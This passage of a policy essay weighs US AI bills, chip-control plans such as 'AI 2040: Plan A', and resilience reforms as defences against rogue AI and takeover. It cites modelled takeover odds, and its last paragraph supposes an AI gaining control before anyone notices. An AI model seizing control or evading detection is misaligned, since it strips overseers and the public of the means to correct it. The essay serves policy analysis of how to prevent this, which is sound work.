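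The thresholds in these measures partly answer the complaint that such rules protect established companies from newcomers. The Kill Switch Act, for example, covers a system offered to others only if it cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million the year before. Small companies would avoid the cost of complying, so the revenue test is good protection against regulatory capture. It is weak protection against rogue AI because it would also exempt a well-funded newcomer with a dangerous model and few sales.

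Companies can also capture their risk assessors. The AI Futures Project expects developers to press assessors to find their models safe, and warns that a government could use the same judgments to punish a company it disliked. It considers limits on computing power less open to such abuse because they apply equally to everyone and require less judgment. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes political favouritism a realistic worry. Amodei would confine the agency to his four dangers and add protections against arbitrary decisions, but the proposal depends on how well those protections work.

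The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verifiers rather than government testers. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the bill, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". New York's car emissions tests are a reason for caution about such competition, because garages with more competitors passed more cars. Competition would be less risky if the government assigned verifiers to developers, or if verifiers owed damages when a model they had approved caused harm.

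### Limits on growth in capability

The SAFE AI Act is the first bill in Congress to address the speed of development directly. It would let the government's AI testing centre require a company to set and keep limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it uses to develop them. The centre could also require a given level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research. Together with the bill's liability clause, these powers would restrain both a developer's pace and its willingness to harm outsiders.

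Most of these powers would start 18 months after the bill became law, which is as long as the whole race in Gan's baseline. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt development, so the government could stop a company before it could set the pace of the company's work.

Congress is slow even before such delays begin. Representative Jay Obernolte's AI legislation appeared in June as a single 269-page draft, and its sponsors had to split it into 11 bills because it concerned up to eight committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

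Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will still lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by President Trump. Public pressure may help them, since 64% of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026).

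A law can keep up better if it lets an agency adjust the limits, as the SAFE AI Act would. The type of limit also matters. In Gan's model, holding research to 5% of computing power adds about 15 months to the takeoff period, but 14 of them come before AI reaches the halfway point in capability. The second half gets only one extra month, though it holds three quarters of the danger at full speed. AI speeds up its own development as it improves, so holding research to a constant share of computing power adds little time when time is most valuable.

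The AI Futures Project offers two alternatives that slow the later stages more. Companies could be allowed to use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. Or outside assessors could estimate the danger from each company, and the government could cap it. The group prefers the second method if officials can carry it out well. Its example is a limit of roughly 1% per company per month, which would lower the total chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. Even this strict limit would be far more permissive than the rules in aviation, the industry Amodei uses as a comparison, where American regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

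The group accepts so much risk because it estimates that Chinese developers would catch up in about a year if American ones stopped. Development under the two minimums on computing power would take 15 months longer than the race in Gan's model, so the United States might have to relax them near the end. A rule that binds only American developers can gain perhaps a year, and in Gan's model the best use of a year still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

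Developers might also move abroad. Moving is unlikely to free them from a rule on sales, because the rule can apply to anyone who sells to Americans. A limit on research is easier to escape in principle, but a frontier developer needs huge data centres that take years to build, and the American government already controls exports of the best chips. The risk that developers will leave is therefore a more serious objection to a permanent limit than to one that lasts a year.

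### Bans and a slower path to 2040

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would remove the reward for winning a domestic race to superintelligence, because nobody would be allowed to own one. According to *Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler, 2026), the bill would permanently outlaw AI far more capable than people and pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safeguards.

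Other countries would still be free to build a superintelligence, and officials would have to judge whether a system would be superintelligent before it was built. If companies kept buying chips during a long pause, they could put far more computing power into research afterwards than before, and the AI Futures Project warns that progress might then be very fast.

In July 2026 that group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for delaying superintelligence until about 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that it calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with companies in several countries advancing slowly under shared rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains how it would work:

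1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and find the existing ones.
2. They move the chips to data centres that each other's auditors can inspect.
3. Companies continue to train and sell models, but only up to a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together.
4. In the mid-2030s development pauses at about the level of the most brilliant people, and those systems work on making more capable AI safe.

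The plan assumes that each country will cheat if it can. Its designers estimate that inspectors could account for 98.5% of the chips, and that a country would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5%. They therefore don't want the slowdown to last much longer than that. They also fear that the agreement might collapse, as earlier arms control treaties did, and that better technology might eventually let someone train dangerous AI on ordinary university computers.

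A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the group's announcement, objects that the plan does nothing to stop researchers from discovering a far more efficient way to train AI. The objection is strong because such a discovery would make the hidden chips more useful and shorten the ten years. Ideas are also much harder to inspect than chips, which are feasible to control partly because they are physical objects made in a few factories.

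No government has adopted the plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even if the audience would probably not listen. The plan still has a practical use, because a shorter, less ambitious agreement would need the same inspections.

### Reform without a slowdown

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will influence the pace of AI's effects more than the technology will. They reject both alarm and inaction, and want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

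If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace of adoption, being a few months ahead is worth less than developers think, because customers will take years to make full use of any model. The contest incentive would be weaker than in Gan's baseline. The main exception is AI research itself, where a developer can use a new model without waiting for anyone outside the company. They take that possibility seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence.

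Resilience also avoids the problem of foreign rivals, because a country that repairs its hospitals' software or prepares for new diseases is safer no matter who builds the most capable model, and it loses no ground in the race. These measures work even against open-weight models that no American regulator can recall. They would help against a rogue AI whose first attacks people could detect and survive, but they would do little against one that gained control before anyone noticed. That possibility is the argument for limiting development as well.
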